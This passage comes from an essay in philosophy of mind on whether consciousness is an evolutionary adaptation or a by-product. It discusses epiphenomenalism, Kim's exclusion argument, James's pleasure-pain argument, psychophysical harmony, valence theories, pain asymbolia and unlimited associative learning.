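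Exclusion seems to have exceptions. If several members of a firing squad hit the prisoner at the same moment, each bullet may have been enough to kill him. But it would be strange if every human action had two sufficient causes. Even then, the man would have reached for the aspirin without the pain, so this does not show that the pain makes a difference. The philosopher William Robinson, who is not the Robinson of *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, defends epiphenomenalism and wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999). He adds that nobody could have evidence for the extra mental cause, because the physical one would always be enough to explain what happened.

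Kim directed his own version at non-reductive physicalists, who reject dualism. They hold that the state of the brain fixes a person's mental properties, but that these properties are not identical to any properties of neurons. One reason is that the same belief might depend on different patterns of activity in different people. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, sets out Kim's reasoning before attacking it. In the headache example, the headache seems to cause a desire for an aspirin. By Kim's reasoning, the desire depends on a brain state, so the headache can produce the desire only by producing that brain state. But the headache also depends on an earlier brain state, which is enough to produce the later one, so the headache itself contributes nothing. Metapsychology's review of Kim's 1998 book, *Mind in a Physical World*, quotes his conclusion that the mental causal relations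 are "only apparent, arising out of a genuine causal process" between the physical states.

Robinson, Maley and Piccinini apply these arguments to evolution, assuming that every biological trait is an adaptation, a by-product or an accident. If epiphenomenalism is true, experience has no effects for selection to act on, so it must be a by-product or an accident. Property dualists who accept completeness and exclusion must draw the same conclusion, because they hold that experience is non-physical and it therefore has no physical effects. For non-reductive physicalists, the argument needs a stronger form of completeness, in which every physical effect has a sufficient cause in fundamental physics. Exclusion then implies that no higher-level property has physical effects, and these physicalists count consciousness as a higher-level property.

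The by-product view gives epiphenomenalists an answer to the old objection that consciousness must have effects because it evolved. They can say that selection favoured the neural events that control behaviour, and that experience came with them. But William James asked why pleasure should then tend to accompany what is useful. And as Robinson, Maley and Piccinini acknowledge, evidence that selection favoured experience would count against every view that implies it did not.

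The argument from non-reductive physicalism proves too much, because being a wing is also a higher-level property. If only the properties of fundamental physics have effects, being a wing has none, and selection cannot have favoured wings for helping animals to fly. There would be no adaptations above the level of particles, so consciousness would be no more of a by-product than the eye.

Block makes a related objection to the exclusion premise. If a sufficient cause at one level excludes causes at every other level, causal power drains from minds to cells, from cells to molecules, and down to the smallest particles. Physicists had not established that there are any smallest particles, and if there are none, nothing would cause anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that, since physics has left this question open, it is also an open question whether cancer ever causes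 death. Nobody should accept that defence, so Block concludes that the exclusion premise is false. He also denies that causes at different levels compete for a fixed amount of work. A hurricane and its molecules can both cause damage, and the hurricane might have caused similar damage if it had consisted of different molecules.

Campbell, in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, denies that Kim's argument threatens the other sciences in this way. He rejects its first step, the idea that an earlier cause of a state competes with the lower-level state that fixes it. If he is right, the argument about minds fails too, because it relies on the same step.

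These objections help physicalists much more than dualists. A hurricane consists of its molecules, and they could not all move in that way without there being a hurricane, so the two are not competing causes. Property dualists typically think that all the events in a brain could occur without experience. Experience would then be an addition to those events, and if they are enough to move the hand, it is hard to see what experience contributes. The exclusion premise is therefore still plausible for dualists, and those who accept completeness have good reason to think experience is not an adaptation.

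### If experience is a brain process

Some physicalists instead deny that the headache and the brain process are distinct. They hold that a headache is a process in the brain, as lightning is an electrical discharge. On this view, the man's reaching for the aspirin has only one cause, and the headache has every effect that the brain process has, so epiphenomenalism is false.

Suppose toothache is a certain pattern of brain activity, just as water is H₂O. If selection favoured that pattern because it led animals to protect damaged teeth, then selection favoured toothache. The toothache could not be a by-product of the pattern, because the two would be the same thing.

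Robinson, Maley and Piccinini say their view is compatible with experiences being identical to brain states, because those brain states might have no biological function. This is right, but it requires experience to be identical to something in the brain that selection did not favour. For example, the neurons in a circuit might fire in step because of how they are connected, although only their firing rate affects what the animal does. If being conscious were the same thing as firing in step, consciousness would be a by-product of the circuit. It would still have physical effects, because the neurons' combined activity would produce electrical signals that an electrode could detect.

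Selection can favour a process for one of its properties and not for another. It favoured heartbeats because they move blood, not because of their sound. Similarly, a single brain event might both guide behaviour and feel like something, with selection favouring it only for the guidance. This by-product view is coherent, but it treats the feeling and the guidance as different properties of the event. William Robinson notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that worries about epiphenomenalism return when we distinguish an event's mental properties from its physical ones. A physicalist who separates the feeling from the guidance has to say which physical property the feeling is. If they instead identify the feeling with the property that selection favoured, they have to accept that selection favoured the feeling.

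The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober have used mice to explain why experience need not add anything to what the brain process does. If someone cuts off the tails of adult mice, their offspring still grow tails of the usual length, which shows that the parents' genes, not their tails, determine the length of the offspring's tails. No experiment could similarly remove a pain while keeping the brain process it is identical to, so it makes no sense to ask what the pain contributes beyond that process. Shapiro and Sober extend this point to mental states that depend on brain states without being identical to them. Baltimore (2010) defends Kim in *Defending the Piggyback Principle against Shapiro and Sober's Empirical Approach*, arguing that the mouse case illustrates only one reason for denying that something has effects. Even if Shapiro and Sober have removed an objection to the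 view that experience has effects, they have not shown that it does.

Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects. Some include usefulness to survival in the definition, which rules out the by-product view. Others can accept that view if the causes and effects that make a state conscious did not help animals survive.

### The problem of reports

If epiphenomenalism is true, nobody has ever said "I am in pain" because of a pain. This leads to the self-stultification objection. *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge* (Strøm-Hansen, 2021) presents William Robinson's version of it. A report of an experience can express knowledge only if the experience helped to cause the report. According to epiphenomenalism, experiences never help to cause reports, so zombies, beings physically identical to us but without experiences, would make the same reports and write the same defences of the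 view. Reports of experience therefore never express knowledge, including those that epiphenomenalists rely on when they say that brain events cause experiences.

This is a problem for epiphenomenalism but not for the by-product view in general. If experience is a by-product that has effects, one of them may be that people talk about it, even if such talk never helped anyone survive or reproduce. Defenders of the by-product view therefore have a good reason to reject epiphenomenalism.

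William Robinson replies that a single brain event causes both the pain and the report. Similarly, a barometer's fall does not cause the storm that follows, but a drop in air pressure causes both, so someone who reads the barometer can know that a storm is likely. People would likewise not normally say that they were in pain unless the brain event that causes pain had occurred.

He argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the ordinary view has no real advantage here. Suppose that pain does cause a brain event, which leads someone to say "I am in pain". The later stages of this process contain no record of whether pain was among the causes. The words convey knowledge of the pain because they would not have occurred without it, and an epiphenomenalist can say the same.

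The philosopher Dwayne Moore objects that two events can have a common cause without either being relevant to the other. He imagines a twig that hits a rock in a stream and knocks off two grains of sand. The stream forks, and one grain stops against the bank while the other floats on for a kilometre and catches on a log. Strøm-Hansen answers that the grains end up in those places by chance, whereas epiphenomenalists think that a law of nature connects each kind of brain event with a kind of experience. This is a good answer if there is such a law.

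Moore also asks how anyone could know that. People can check a barometer by waiting to see whether a storm arrives. To check a law connecting brain events with pains, they would need to remember which pains had accompanied which brain events. Michael Pauen argued in 2006 that epiphenomenalists cannot trust such memories. If past experiences had no effect on the brain, memories stored there would be the same whether or not the experiences had occurred.

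Alexander Staudacher compares Pauen's challenge to the demand that people prove they are not brains in vats. Physicists don't have to meet that demand before studying the world, and he thinks epiphenomenalists need not meet Pauen's either. Strøm-Hansen makes a similar reply to Moore's further complaint that the epiphenomenalist is like someone who happens to read the right time from a stopped clock. Strøm-Hansen says the connection between brain and experience could have been different, but so could the law of gravity, and astronomers still know how the planets move.

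These replies show that people could know their own experiences if epiphenomenalism were true and the right laws held. But the comparison with gravity is weak, because astronomers believe in gravity on the basis of its effects on things they can observe. If epiphenomenalism is true, experience does not help explain why anyone says or writes that it exists. Chalmers suggests that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, and that an experience is part of the belief that one is having it. This might justify the belief without any causal link, but what people say would still have only physical causes.

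### Kastrup and Coyne

Early in 2020, Jerry Coyne and the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup argued about whether consciousness could have evolved. In *Consciousness Cannot Have Evolved*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Kastrup argued that materialism describes the world entirely in quantities, such as mass and charge, and that under materialism only quantities can have effects. The experience of seeing red is not a quantity, he argued, and nobody could convey it to a blind person by stating the frequency of red light. If materialism is true, experience therefore has no effects, and selection cannot have favoured it. Kastrup concluded that consciousness did not evolve and has existed from the beginning as an irreducible fact of nature.

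Coyne's main reply, in *Muddled philosopher* (2020), was that traits can evolve without being favoured by selection. His example was blood, which is red only because haemoglobin is, and he also mentioned genetic drift. Changes to the brain can alter or remove consciousness, so Coyne took consciousness to be a property of the brain. He concluded that since the brain evolved, consciousness must have evolved too, whether or not selection favoured it.

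Coyne also denied that materialism allows only quantities, arguing that people can tell they have a liver without measuring anything. This misses the point, because Kastrup's claim was about what livers consist of according to physics. Coyne also suggested that selection might have favoured some feelings, since the pleasure of orgasm leads people to have sex. That suggestion requires experience to have effects, while his point about by-products holds either way. Coyne said he did not know whether consciousness was an adaptation or a by-product.

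In a blog post, Kastrup (2020) replied that Coyne had conceded that consciousness has no function under physicalism. But a by-product lacks only an adaptive function and can still have effects. The redness of blood is a by-product, yet it shows in people's faces when they blush. Coyne could accept that selection did not favour experience without accepting that experience does nothing.

Kastrup and Coyne therefore reject different premises. Kastrup rejects materialism, which he thinks would make experience powerless. Coyne keeps materialism and denies that every evolved trait was selected for. Coyne's evidence from the brain does not refute Kastrup, an idealist who regards the brain as the outward appearance of mental processes. It also does not refute property dualists, who agree that experience depends on the brain.

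Kastrup also argued that if evolution could produce something as remarkable as consciousness without selecting for it, evolutionary theory would allow anything and so predict nothing. But a by-product explanation still has to identify the selected trait and its link to the by-product, so it cannot explain every possible trait. His stronger objection was that the kind of complexity that makes a brain good at thinking need not be the kind that produces experience. Coyne had suggested that consciousness appears once a nervous system is complex enough, but he had not explained why.

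In an interview with Mind Matters (2020), Kastrup considered the possibility that consciousness needs very little complexity and so could easily have arisen without being selected for. He said this leads directly to views such as panpsychism, on which consciousness is present throughout nature, or to idealism. But a simple trait can still require particular conditions. A navel, for example, forms only in animals that had an umbilical cord.

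## Why pleasure and pain match what helps and harms an animal

Burns, thirst and suffocation are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. The philosopher and psychologist William James thought this pattern showed that feelings affect what animals do. He made the argument in 1879 and again in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), as an objection to the view that experience has no physical effects. It also bears on the by-product view, because if natural selection adjusted which things hurt and which please, it shaped at least that part of experience for its effects on behavior.

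### James's argument

The epiphenomenalist William Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, calls the argument formidable. He sets it out roughly like this:

1. Harmful things mostly feel unpleasant, and useful things mostly feel pleasant.
2. If pleasure and pain affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this match.
3. If they do not affect behaviour, nothing explains it.
4. Therefore the hypothesis that they affect behaviour is the better one.

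James did not think the match was perfect. Many people enjoy getting drunk, which is bad for them, but he thought such exceptions involved things that were not vital or not universal. To illustrate the second premise, he imagined an animal that enjoyed suffocating. If the pleasure led it to put its head under water, it would live only four or five minutes. If pleasure had no effects, he saw no reason why burning should not feel delightful and breathing agonizing.

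Pleasure and pain would be unlikely to match benefit and harm closely by chance. Suppose that each of ten experiences that matter to survival could equally well have been pleasant or unpleasant. Only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements matches in every case. James allowed exceptions, so a fairer test is whether at least eight of the ten match, which happens in 56 arrangements, or about one in 18. With twenty experiences, the chance of at least sixteen matches is about one in 170.

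If feelings affect behaviour, selection removes mismatches between what feels good or bad to an animal and what helps or harms it. Suppose half the animals in a population find drinking unpleasant, so they drink less and leave 5 per cent fewer offspring than the rest. If their offspring inherit the dislike, animals with it will make up only about 0.6 per cent of the population after 100 generations. If the feeling has no effect on behaviour, both kinds of animal drink the same amount and selection favours neither.

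### The polar bear's coat

Karl Popper gave a simpler argument in 1978, which Mørch distinguishes from James's in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*. Popper argued that if experience had no effects, it would be useless and so could not have evolved. Frank Jackson gave the best-known reply in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), arguing that experience could have evolved as a by-product of useful brain processes. His example is the polar bear's thick coat, which evolved because warmth helps the bear survive in the Arctic. A thick coat is unavoidably heavy, and the weight slows the bear down, but this does less harm than the warmth does good.

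This defeats Popper's argument but not James's. Popper asked why animals would have feelings if feelings were useless, whereas James asked why pain goes with burns and not with food. The bear's warm coat is heavy because it needs a lot of hair, and hair has weight. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why the brain process that makes an animal pull away from a fire feels bad. The coat's weight also has effects, so it is an example of a by-product but not of an epiphenomenon, which would have none.

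Jackson also replied to people who find it obvious that pain makes us avoid things. His example is a Western in which Lee Marvin's fist moves across the screen and then John Wayne's head moves the same way. The first image seems to cause the second, but the projector and the film produce both. A brain process might similarly produce both the pain and the avoidance. But the images in the film match because actors performed the fight in front of a camera, and an epiphenomenalist still has to explain why pains match injuries. In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson later gave up his main argument that experience is non-physical, but his reply about the coat does not depend on that argument.

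### What a law of nature would change

The calculation with ten experiences assumed that each feeling could vary while the rest of the animal stayed the same. An epiphenomenalist can deny this by proposing a law of nature that makes every brain process that drives avoidance feel unpleasant and every process that drives approach feel pleasant. Selection favours animals in which burns set off an avoidance process. Under this law, burns hurt those animals, even though the pain itself has no effects, and no mutant can enjoy burns while still avoiding them. All ten experiences then match what helps or harms the animal.

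The law itself now looks improbable. Under the opposite law, avoidance would feel pleasant and every experience would be mismatched. If these were the only two possible laws and equally likely, the chance of a full match would be one in two. If each of the ten brain processes had its own law, the chance would again be one in 1,024.

A law of this kind would also explain some other facts that seem to favour James. *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* emphasises that, on his view, the pleasures and pains essential to life have innate patterns, are systematically linked to preceding brain states, and are universal among humans. Under such a law, people would share these feelings because they share the relevant brain processes. In *The function(s) of consciousness*, the biologist Thurston Lacalli argues that one or a few lucky mutations might have made a single brain pathway conscious,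 but that many distinguishable feelings could hardly have arisen unless each was useful. However, if different brain processes feel different, selection for different processes would produce different feelings whether or not the feelings did anything.

James's own hypothesis also depends on a law, that pleasure attracts animals and pain repels them. Suppose instead that feelings affect behaviour, but pain attracts animals and pleasure repels them. Selection would then favour animals that found fire pleasant and food painful, because they would avoid fire and seek food. They would survive as well as real animals do. If feelings have uniform effects, selection makes the ten experiences consistent with one another, but they could all match what helps and harms the animal or all be reversed. The chance of a match is one in two, the same as under the epiphenomenalist's general law.

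Joseph Corabi (2014), in *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument*, believes he has decisively refuted arguments of this kind. William Robinson accepts his point that even under interactionism, the view that non-physical experiences and the brain affect each other, natural selection cannot explain why pain leads to avoidance and pleasure to approach, because selection works with whatever laws there are.

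Physicalists have a similar difficulty. If neuroscientists discovered that unpleasantness is identical to a brain process that drives avoidance, nobody could have predicted this from a description of the process. For all anyone knew, the process might have turned out to be pleasantness. A physicalist can reply that a true identity could not have been otherwise. But as Mørch reports, Corabi answers that this does not make the match any more predictable. Similarly, claiming that everything that happens is necessary would not help to explain any particular event.

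Some physicalists say that identities need no explanation, since nobody asks why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. William Robinson thinks the identity of a pain with a brain process is puzzling in a way that ordinary identities are not. Others could define pain as whatever state makes an animal avoid things, which would make the connection with avoidance true by definition. Mørch objects that anyone who understood the word "pain" should then have found nothing puzzling in James's question. Most people do seem to have a concept of how pain feels that doesn't settle what pain does.

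Corabi and William Robinson also disagree about what the evidence is. Corabi wants it stated as specifically as possible, for example that a certain kind of cut produces a certain kind of pain and a certain movement. Robinson replies that such statements leave out whether the cut is harmful and whether the experience is unpleasant, the only things James's argument concerns. Natural selection also gives no reason to expect exact feelings, because once a cut hurts enough to make an animal avoid it, a precise amount of pain adds little advantage. Robinson seems right about this. He still thinks that epiphenomenalists must either explain the match or show that their rivals cannot.

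If experience is a by-product that still has effects, the explanation for why feelings match what helps and harms an animal depends on whether those effects matter to survival. If pain makes an animal avoid harm, natural selection could act on it, and finding burns painful would be an adaptation even if the capacity for experience first arose as a by-product. If pain's effects make no difference to survival, the match must come from a link between feelings and the brain processes that do drive behaviour.

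### Psychophysical harmony

Philosophers now discuss James's puzzle as part of a wider problem called psychophysical harmony. Cutter and Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, use the term for the strikingly fortunate ways in which experiences are matched with physical states and with one another. Pain, for example, is accompanied by avoidance, which is what pain gives a person reason to do. People also tend to say they are having a certain experience when they are having it. Cutter and Crummett begin by assuming dualism and that every physical event in human behaviour has a sufficient physical cause, then argue that their argument depends little on these assumptions. They conclude that harmony supports theism, since a god who valued it could have chosen laws that produce it.

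Others take harmony as a reason to doubt dualism. David Chalmers remarked that the connection between consciousness and what people say about it can seem lucky, and Pautz (2020) later formulated the problem differently in *Consciousness and Coincidence*. One response he considers is illusionism, roughly the view that experience as we ordinarily conceive of it does not exist. If so, behaviour has nothing to match. According to *Consciousness, Harmony, Anthropic Reasoning*, both see harmony as a serious problem for at least some versions of dualism, and neither offers dualists a solution.

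Mørch uses the problem to argue for a particular view of how feelings have effects. She first argues that chance is a poor explanation of the match. Pain might have accompanied harmful, useful or neutral things, and so might pleasure. If all nine combinations were equally likely, the actual one would have had a one in nine chance of occurring. That probability is much higher than one in 1,024, but still low enough to make a better explanation worth looking for.

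Some cosmologists explain why the laws of physics permit life by supposing that there are many universes and noting that observers can exist only in those that permit it. This reasoning does not explain why pleasure and pain match what helps and harms an animal, because creatures that enjoyed burns but avoided them anyway would also survive to observe the mismatch. Mørch agrees that a fortunate pattern can suggest that someone arranged it, as when the same person wins a lottery ten times in a row. She sets theism aside because of its other problems, including the problem of evil, but accepts that readers who do not share these doubts could treat it as a rival explanation.

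Her own explanation, which she calls the phenomenal powers view, is that pain makes people try to avoid it simply because of how it feels. On this view, no separate law connects pain with avoidance, so there is no law that could have made pain attract people instead. People may still put up with pain for other reasons, as when they clean a wound. Given that pain repels and pleasure attracts, selection favours animals that feel pain when something harms them and pleasure when something helps them.

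To support this view, Mørch imagines a woman called Maya. A medical condition has kept her from ever feeling pain, and she does not know that people avoid it. After doctors cure her, she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya could tell from this one experience that pain will always make people try to avoid it unless they have some other motive. Mørch also finds it inconceivable that the feel of pain alone could make someone seek more of it.

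The example is persuasive about what Maya would believe, but less so about what causes her behaviour. When she steps on the nail, she also feels a strong urge to make the pain stop. She may be predicting what other people will do from that urge, and an unconscious brain process could have produced both the urge and the pain. Mørch considers the related suggestion that evolution built in our expectation that pain repels. She replies that a built-in expectation should prevent us from imagining pain with other effects, yet we can easily imagine this if we suppose that pain acts through external laws. This helps her case, but what people can imagine is weak evidence about how brains work. She also grants that her view predicts only that animals try to avoid pain, so she must also assume that trying usually succeeds.

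If the phenomenal powers view is true, it is strong evidence against treating pain and pleasure as mere by-products, because natural selection could act on them through how they feel. Physicalists may not be able to accept the view, however. Mørch thinks it is compatible with physicalism at first sight, but doubts that the two are fully compatible.

The physicist Adrian Kent (2016) raises a similar puzzle in *Quanta and Qualia*. Suppose a complete physical theory predicts everything a human body does without mentioning consciousness. It would explain how someone escapes from a tiger, and how people evolved to be good at escaping, even if the person were conscious of nothing, or only of the number of certain particles in their kneecaps. So it wouldn't explain why people are in fact conscious of the tiger. It also wouldn't explain why they mostly find useful things pleasant and harmful things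 painful, which Kent thinks makes the problem worse.

Awareness of the tiger is easier to explain. If experience accompanies the brain processes that guide the escape, it should be about the tiger, because those processes carry information about the tiger and not about particles in the kneecaps. Kent would ask why experience accompanies those processes. He estimates that the brain's neurons send about 10¹³ signals per second, while people deciding whether a string of letters is a word may process only about 100 bits per second. Any law connecting brains with experience would therefore have to specify a very small part of what the brain does. It is harder to explain in this way why experience is pleasant or unpleasant, because accurate information about a tiger need not be unpleasant.

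Kent concludes that consciousness does have effects, and that physicists should test whether conscious observers deviate slightly from the predictions of quantum theory. But he concedes that evidence of such effects would not obviously explain why pain has the effects it does, because equations describing how consciousness affects matter might work equally well if the labels "painful" and "pleasant" were swapped.

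Another version of the puzzle is why there is any experience at all. In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid asks why the laws connecting matter and consciousness apply to states that the universe contains. The laws could have linked pain to an arrangement of particles that never occurs, for example. Explaining why pain goes with avoidance would not solve this problem.

### A common currency for decisions

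James also had a theory of what feelings do. He thought that a large brain can respond to very slight changes in its surroundings, but that this sensitivity also makes it unstable, so it may easily do something useless. He compared its behaviour to throws of dice, and suggested that consciousness loads the dice by strengthening the activity that serves the animal's interests and weakening the rest.

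Valence has a similar role in some current theories. An animal often has to choose between things that have little in common, such as staying warm and getting food. The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that pleasure serves as a common currency for comparing them. For example, if a rat's walk through the cold counts as −3 and the food at the end as +5, the total is +2 and the rat goes. If the weather gets worse and the walk counts as −6, the total is −1 and the rat stays in its nest. *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which rats put up with cold to get tastier food.

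In *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2025), the philosopher Walter Veit argues that conscious valence evolved as such a currency. He thinks it reflects how much the available actions would contribute to survival and reproduction, and that it helped animals deal with increasingly complicated trade-offs. Jonathan Birch, whose view Mikhalevich discusses alongside Veit's, thinks an experience with valence contains a command, roughly to get more of this experience or less of it.

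A common scale makes decisions easier because the animal needs only one value for each need, not a separate rule for every pair of needs. With ten kinds of need, that means ten values instead of 45 rules. This is a good reason to expect valence to evolve, but it does not show that valence has to involve feeling. The rat could make the same choices if its brain computed −3 and +5 unconsciously. Christian de Weerd, one of the critics Veit replies to, asks whether Cambrian animals might have evaluated their options without consciousness.

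### Whether valence and experience are one trait

Mikhalevich argues that this gap challenges the whole family of theories. Even if valence is an adaptation because it helps animals choose, consciousness could still be a by-product of valence. To show that consciousness is an adaptation, defenders of these theories have to establish how it is related to valence, and that the two belong to the same trait.

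Peter Carruthers distinguishes two accounts of valence. On the hedonic account, valence is the intrinsic goodness or badness of how an experience feels, so all valence is conscious. On the representational account, valence represents how good or bad something is for the animal, much as a visual state might represent how far away a tree is. Such a representation may or may not be conscious. Carruthers prefers a representational account, partly because he considers it simpler. Mikhalevich, who draws on his work, replies that simplicity alone does not make an explanation more likely to be true.

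These accounts lead to different views about which organisms feel anything. Bacteria approach some substances and withdraw from others. If that is enough for valence, and valence is always conscious, then bacteria are conscious. Few people would accept this, but a defender of the hedonic account can deny that approach and withdrawal are enough for valence. As Mikhalevich notes, animals do not automatically approach what they value or avoid what they disvalue.

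Evidence from human emotion does not settle the matter either. People's moods often influence their judgements without their realising it, but this does not establish that valence can guide behaviour unconsciously, because someone can feel irritable all morning without recognising the mood as irritation. The mood would then be conscious but unidentified. Even if human valence is sometimes unconscious, conscious valence may allow animals to learn things that unconscious valence does not. Mikhalevich cites a speculation of this kind by Mahr and Fischer, which leaves open the possibility that simple animals manage without feelings while animals with more complicated lives need them.

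On the representational account, consciousness is a by-product if valence produces it, but an adaptation if it produces valence, because it then makes possible everything valence does. Mikhalevich, however, finds it hard to see how consciousness could produce a mere representation of value. The two might instead contribute separately to the same process. For example, valence might rank the options while experience helps the animal remember the ranking. Consciousness would then also be an adaptation if selection favoured it for that contribution.

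The hedonic account makes valence and feeling inseparable, but Mikhalevich uses her example of feathers that are always blue to argue that this does not guarantee that consciousness is an adaptation. The example is less convincing when applied to valence. We can imagine changing a feather's colour without stopping the feather from working. If valence is itself a felt quality, however, removing the feeling removes the valence, and nothing is left to perform its function. A critic would have to imagine an unconscious signal in its place. Such a signal might work just as well, but this would show only that evolution could have used something else, which is compatible with weak adaptationism.

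Whether consciousness is part of the adaptation also depends on how biologists divide organisms into traits. They could group features by what selection favoured them for, by how they look, or by what suits a particular research project. If observable features that always occur together count as one trait, valence and consciousness might be one trait merely because nobody finds them apart. If traits depend on the purposes of research, there may be no further fact about whether consciousness is part of the adaptation. Mikhalevich uses the approach based on selection for the sake of argument. One can avoid some of this difficulty with a causal question, because its answer does not depend on how many traits one counts. That question is whether ancestors with conscious valence chose or learned better than relatives without it, and whether they did so because of the feeling.

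Defenders of the by-product view can also use the representational account to explain James's match. Selection would favour brains that represented burns as bad and food as good. If experience takes its character from what the brain represents, burns would feel bad and food would feel good even if the feelings had no further effect. One general connection would then explain what would otherwise be ten separate coincidences. The account still does not explain why representing something as bad should feel like anything.

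### Feeling as an end in itself

Moncoucy and colleagues think that consciousness began as an adaptation and then developed independently of its original function. They argue that no animal can directly tell how an action will affect its reproductive success, because this depends on things it cannot observe, such as the size of the next generation's gene pool. Selection therefore favoured feelings that roughly indicated what was good or bad for the animal. Thirst, for example, gets more unpleasant the longer an animal goes without water, which signals its condition and motivates it to act.

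These signals would have been useless unless other brain systems responded to them. Moncoucy and colleagues think these systems evolved together with the feelings and allowed animals to remember what had hurt, compare options and avoid danger in advance. Pain often comes too late to cause the first reaction. People pull their hand away from a hot stove by reflex before they feel the burn. On this account, they learn from the pain not to touch the stove again.

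Once animals could learn what produced good feelings, they could pursue those feelings for their own sake. When food was scarce, sweetness indicated a valuable source of energy. Now that sugar is cheap and plentiful, people eat enough of it to damage their health because they like the taste. Moncoucy and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law in economics, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also mention masturbation and parachuting from buildings and cliffs, and describe the growing pursuit of feelings for their own sake as a runaway process.

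Moncoucy and colleagues offer this as a reason to deny that feeling is merely a by-product. They argue that people who pursue pleasure are trying to have an experience, not to stimulate certain receptors in the brain. They infer that the experience itself affects behaviour, beyond the effects of the processes that regulate the body.

A weakness of this inference is that an unconscious reward signal would produce the same taste for sugar. If evolution had calibrated the signal when sugar was rare, the animal would eat too much once sugar became common, whether or not eating it felt like anything. Moncoucy and colleagues accept that an unconscious system could in principle do the signalling, though they consider this only a logical possibility, not something that could have happened given our evolutionary history. But the runaway process is not itself evidence that the signal had to be conscious.

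The other weakness is that people can want something without knowing what it consists of. Someone can want a glass of water without thinking of H₂O, even though water is H₂O. In the same way, people who seek pleasure may be seeking a certain brain process without thinking of it that way. If experience attracts people in its own right, this is evidence against epiphenomenalism. But people can also come to value a by-product, since they enjoy many things that selection did not favour for giving enjoyment. So the proposal that feelings first spread because they indicated what was good for the animal needs separate support.

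### Pain that does not trouble the patient

Moncoucy and colleagues look for that support in pain asymbolia, a condition in which patients notice pain but do not mind it. They can say where an injury is, but they show no distress and do not ask for the painful stimulus to stop. They also fail to protect themselves in the usual way, even when the stimulus could cause lasting damage. The cause is typically brain damage between the cingulate gyrus and the insular cortex, or drugs that act on the opioid system, rather than a fault in the nerves that detect injury. After surgeons cut part of the anterior cingulate cortex to relieve chronic pain, some patients also report that they still feel the pain but no longer care about it.

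This is good evidence that detecting an injury is not enough to make someone act on it. It also counts against the idea that any experience of pain is enough, because these patients still experience something. Moncoucy and colleagues go further and conclude that pain is useful because of its conscious unpleasantness. But the damage that removes the unpleasantness also disrupts the brain's processing of emotional signals. If that processing normally drives self-protection unconsciously and produces the unpleasant feeling as a by-product, the patients would behave the same way. Huxley's experiments on frogs had the same problem.

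Moncoucy and colleagues also use asymbolia to illustrate their claim that a signal does not feel like anything until the appropriate brain systems respond to it. The condition supports at most a narrower claim, because patients still feel the sensation of pain but do not find it unpleasant. At least one part of pain can therefore be conscious without the systems that make people care about it.

Asymbolia might also seem to refute the phenomenal powers view, because these patients feel pain without trying to avoid it. Mørch replies that their pain does not feel like ordinary pain. She draws on the philosopher Nikola Grahek, who divides pain into a sensory and an affective component, both conscious. On his account, asymbolia leaves only the sensory component. If he is right, these patients lack the component that Mørch thinks makes people avoid pain. There are also reports of the reverse case,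 in which someone feels pure unpleasantness but cannot describe it any further.

This reply is reasonable, but it means that asymbolia cannot show that the affective component works through how it feels. A better test would be to study someone who felt no unpleasantness but whose brain still processed the threat normally. If that person protected the injury, learned to avoid its cause and weighed the harm against possible rewards as well as other people do, the unpleasant feeling would probably be a by-product of the processing. If those abilities suffered although the rest of the processing was intact, this would be evidence that the feeling contributes something. Nobody has yet found a way to separate the feeling from the processing like this, and it would be impossible if the feeling is identical to part of the processing.

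## How small improvements in nervous systems could lead to consciousness

Charles Darwin explained how the eye could have evolved from cells that only detect light through a series of small changes, each of which helped an animal see a little better. Several scientists have proposed a similar series for consciousness. They begin with nervous systems that need not feel anything and add one useful ability at a time. They disagree about whether the most important ability is open-ended learning, the control of attention, the sharing of information around the brain, or an alarm that overrides everything else when the body is in danger.

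Consciousness is harder than the eye to explain as the result of a series of small improvements. Every change to the eye improved vision, so the last step was the same kind of change as the first. Mikhalevich points out that scientists have explained the evolution of cognition in very similar ways without referring to experience. Anyone who explains consciousness this way therefore also has to explain what experience added.

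### Open-ended learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have spent more than two decades on an account of how consciousness evolved that is based on learning. In their account, the simplest animals have fixed reflexes. A sea slug pulls in its gill when touched, which protects the gill but only helps against dangers that slugs have met for many generations. Simple conditioning adds some flexibility. If a light touch repeatedly comes just before a shock, the slug starts to respond more strongly to the touch, so it is already protecting itself when the shock arrives.

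A slug can form only a narrow range of such associations. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) describes a much more powerful kind of learning with five features. In one of its examples, an animal might learn about a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a particular smell. Suppose the object is a wasp, and it stings a young bird that tries to eat it.

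A bird stung by a wasp learns to avoid the combination of stripes, buzz and smell. An animal that could attach a value only to single features might avoid everything yellow, including tasty caterpillars. The combination is new to the bird, which has no reflex for it and has never been rewarded or punished with it. The bird connects the buzzing with the pain even if the buzzing stops a moment before the pain begins. Later it sees wasps leaving a papery nest and avoids the nest too, although no nest has ever stung it. If it then finds an abandoned nest with edible grubs inside, it quickly stops avoiding nests.

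These abilities allow an enormous number of associations. If the bird can distinguish 20 colour patterns, 20 sounds and 20 smells, it can learn 60 single features but 8,000 combinations of a pattern, a sound and a smell (20 × 20 × 20). It can also link the combinations into chains. Birch and colleagues call this unlimited associative learning, because no animal lives long enough to form every association it could.

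They use this kind of learning as a transition marker for consciousness, without claiming that consciousness consists of it. The idea of a transition marker comes from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they broadly agree on what living systems do, such as maintaining a boundary and reproducing. Open-ended heredity, of the kind DNA provides, arguably cannot arise without systems that do all of these things, so life already existed wherever such heredity first arose.

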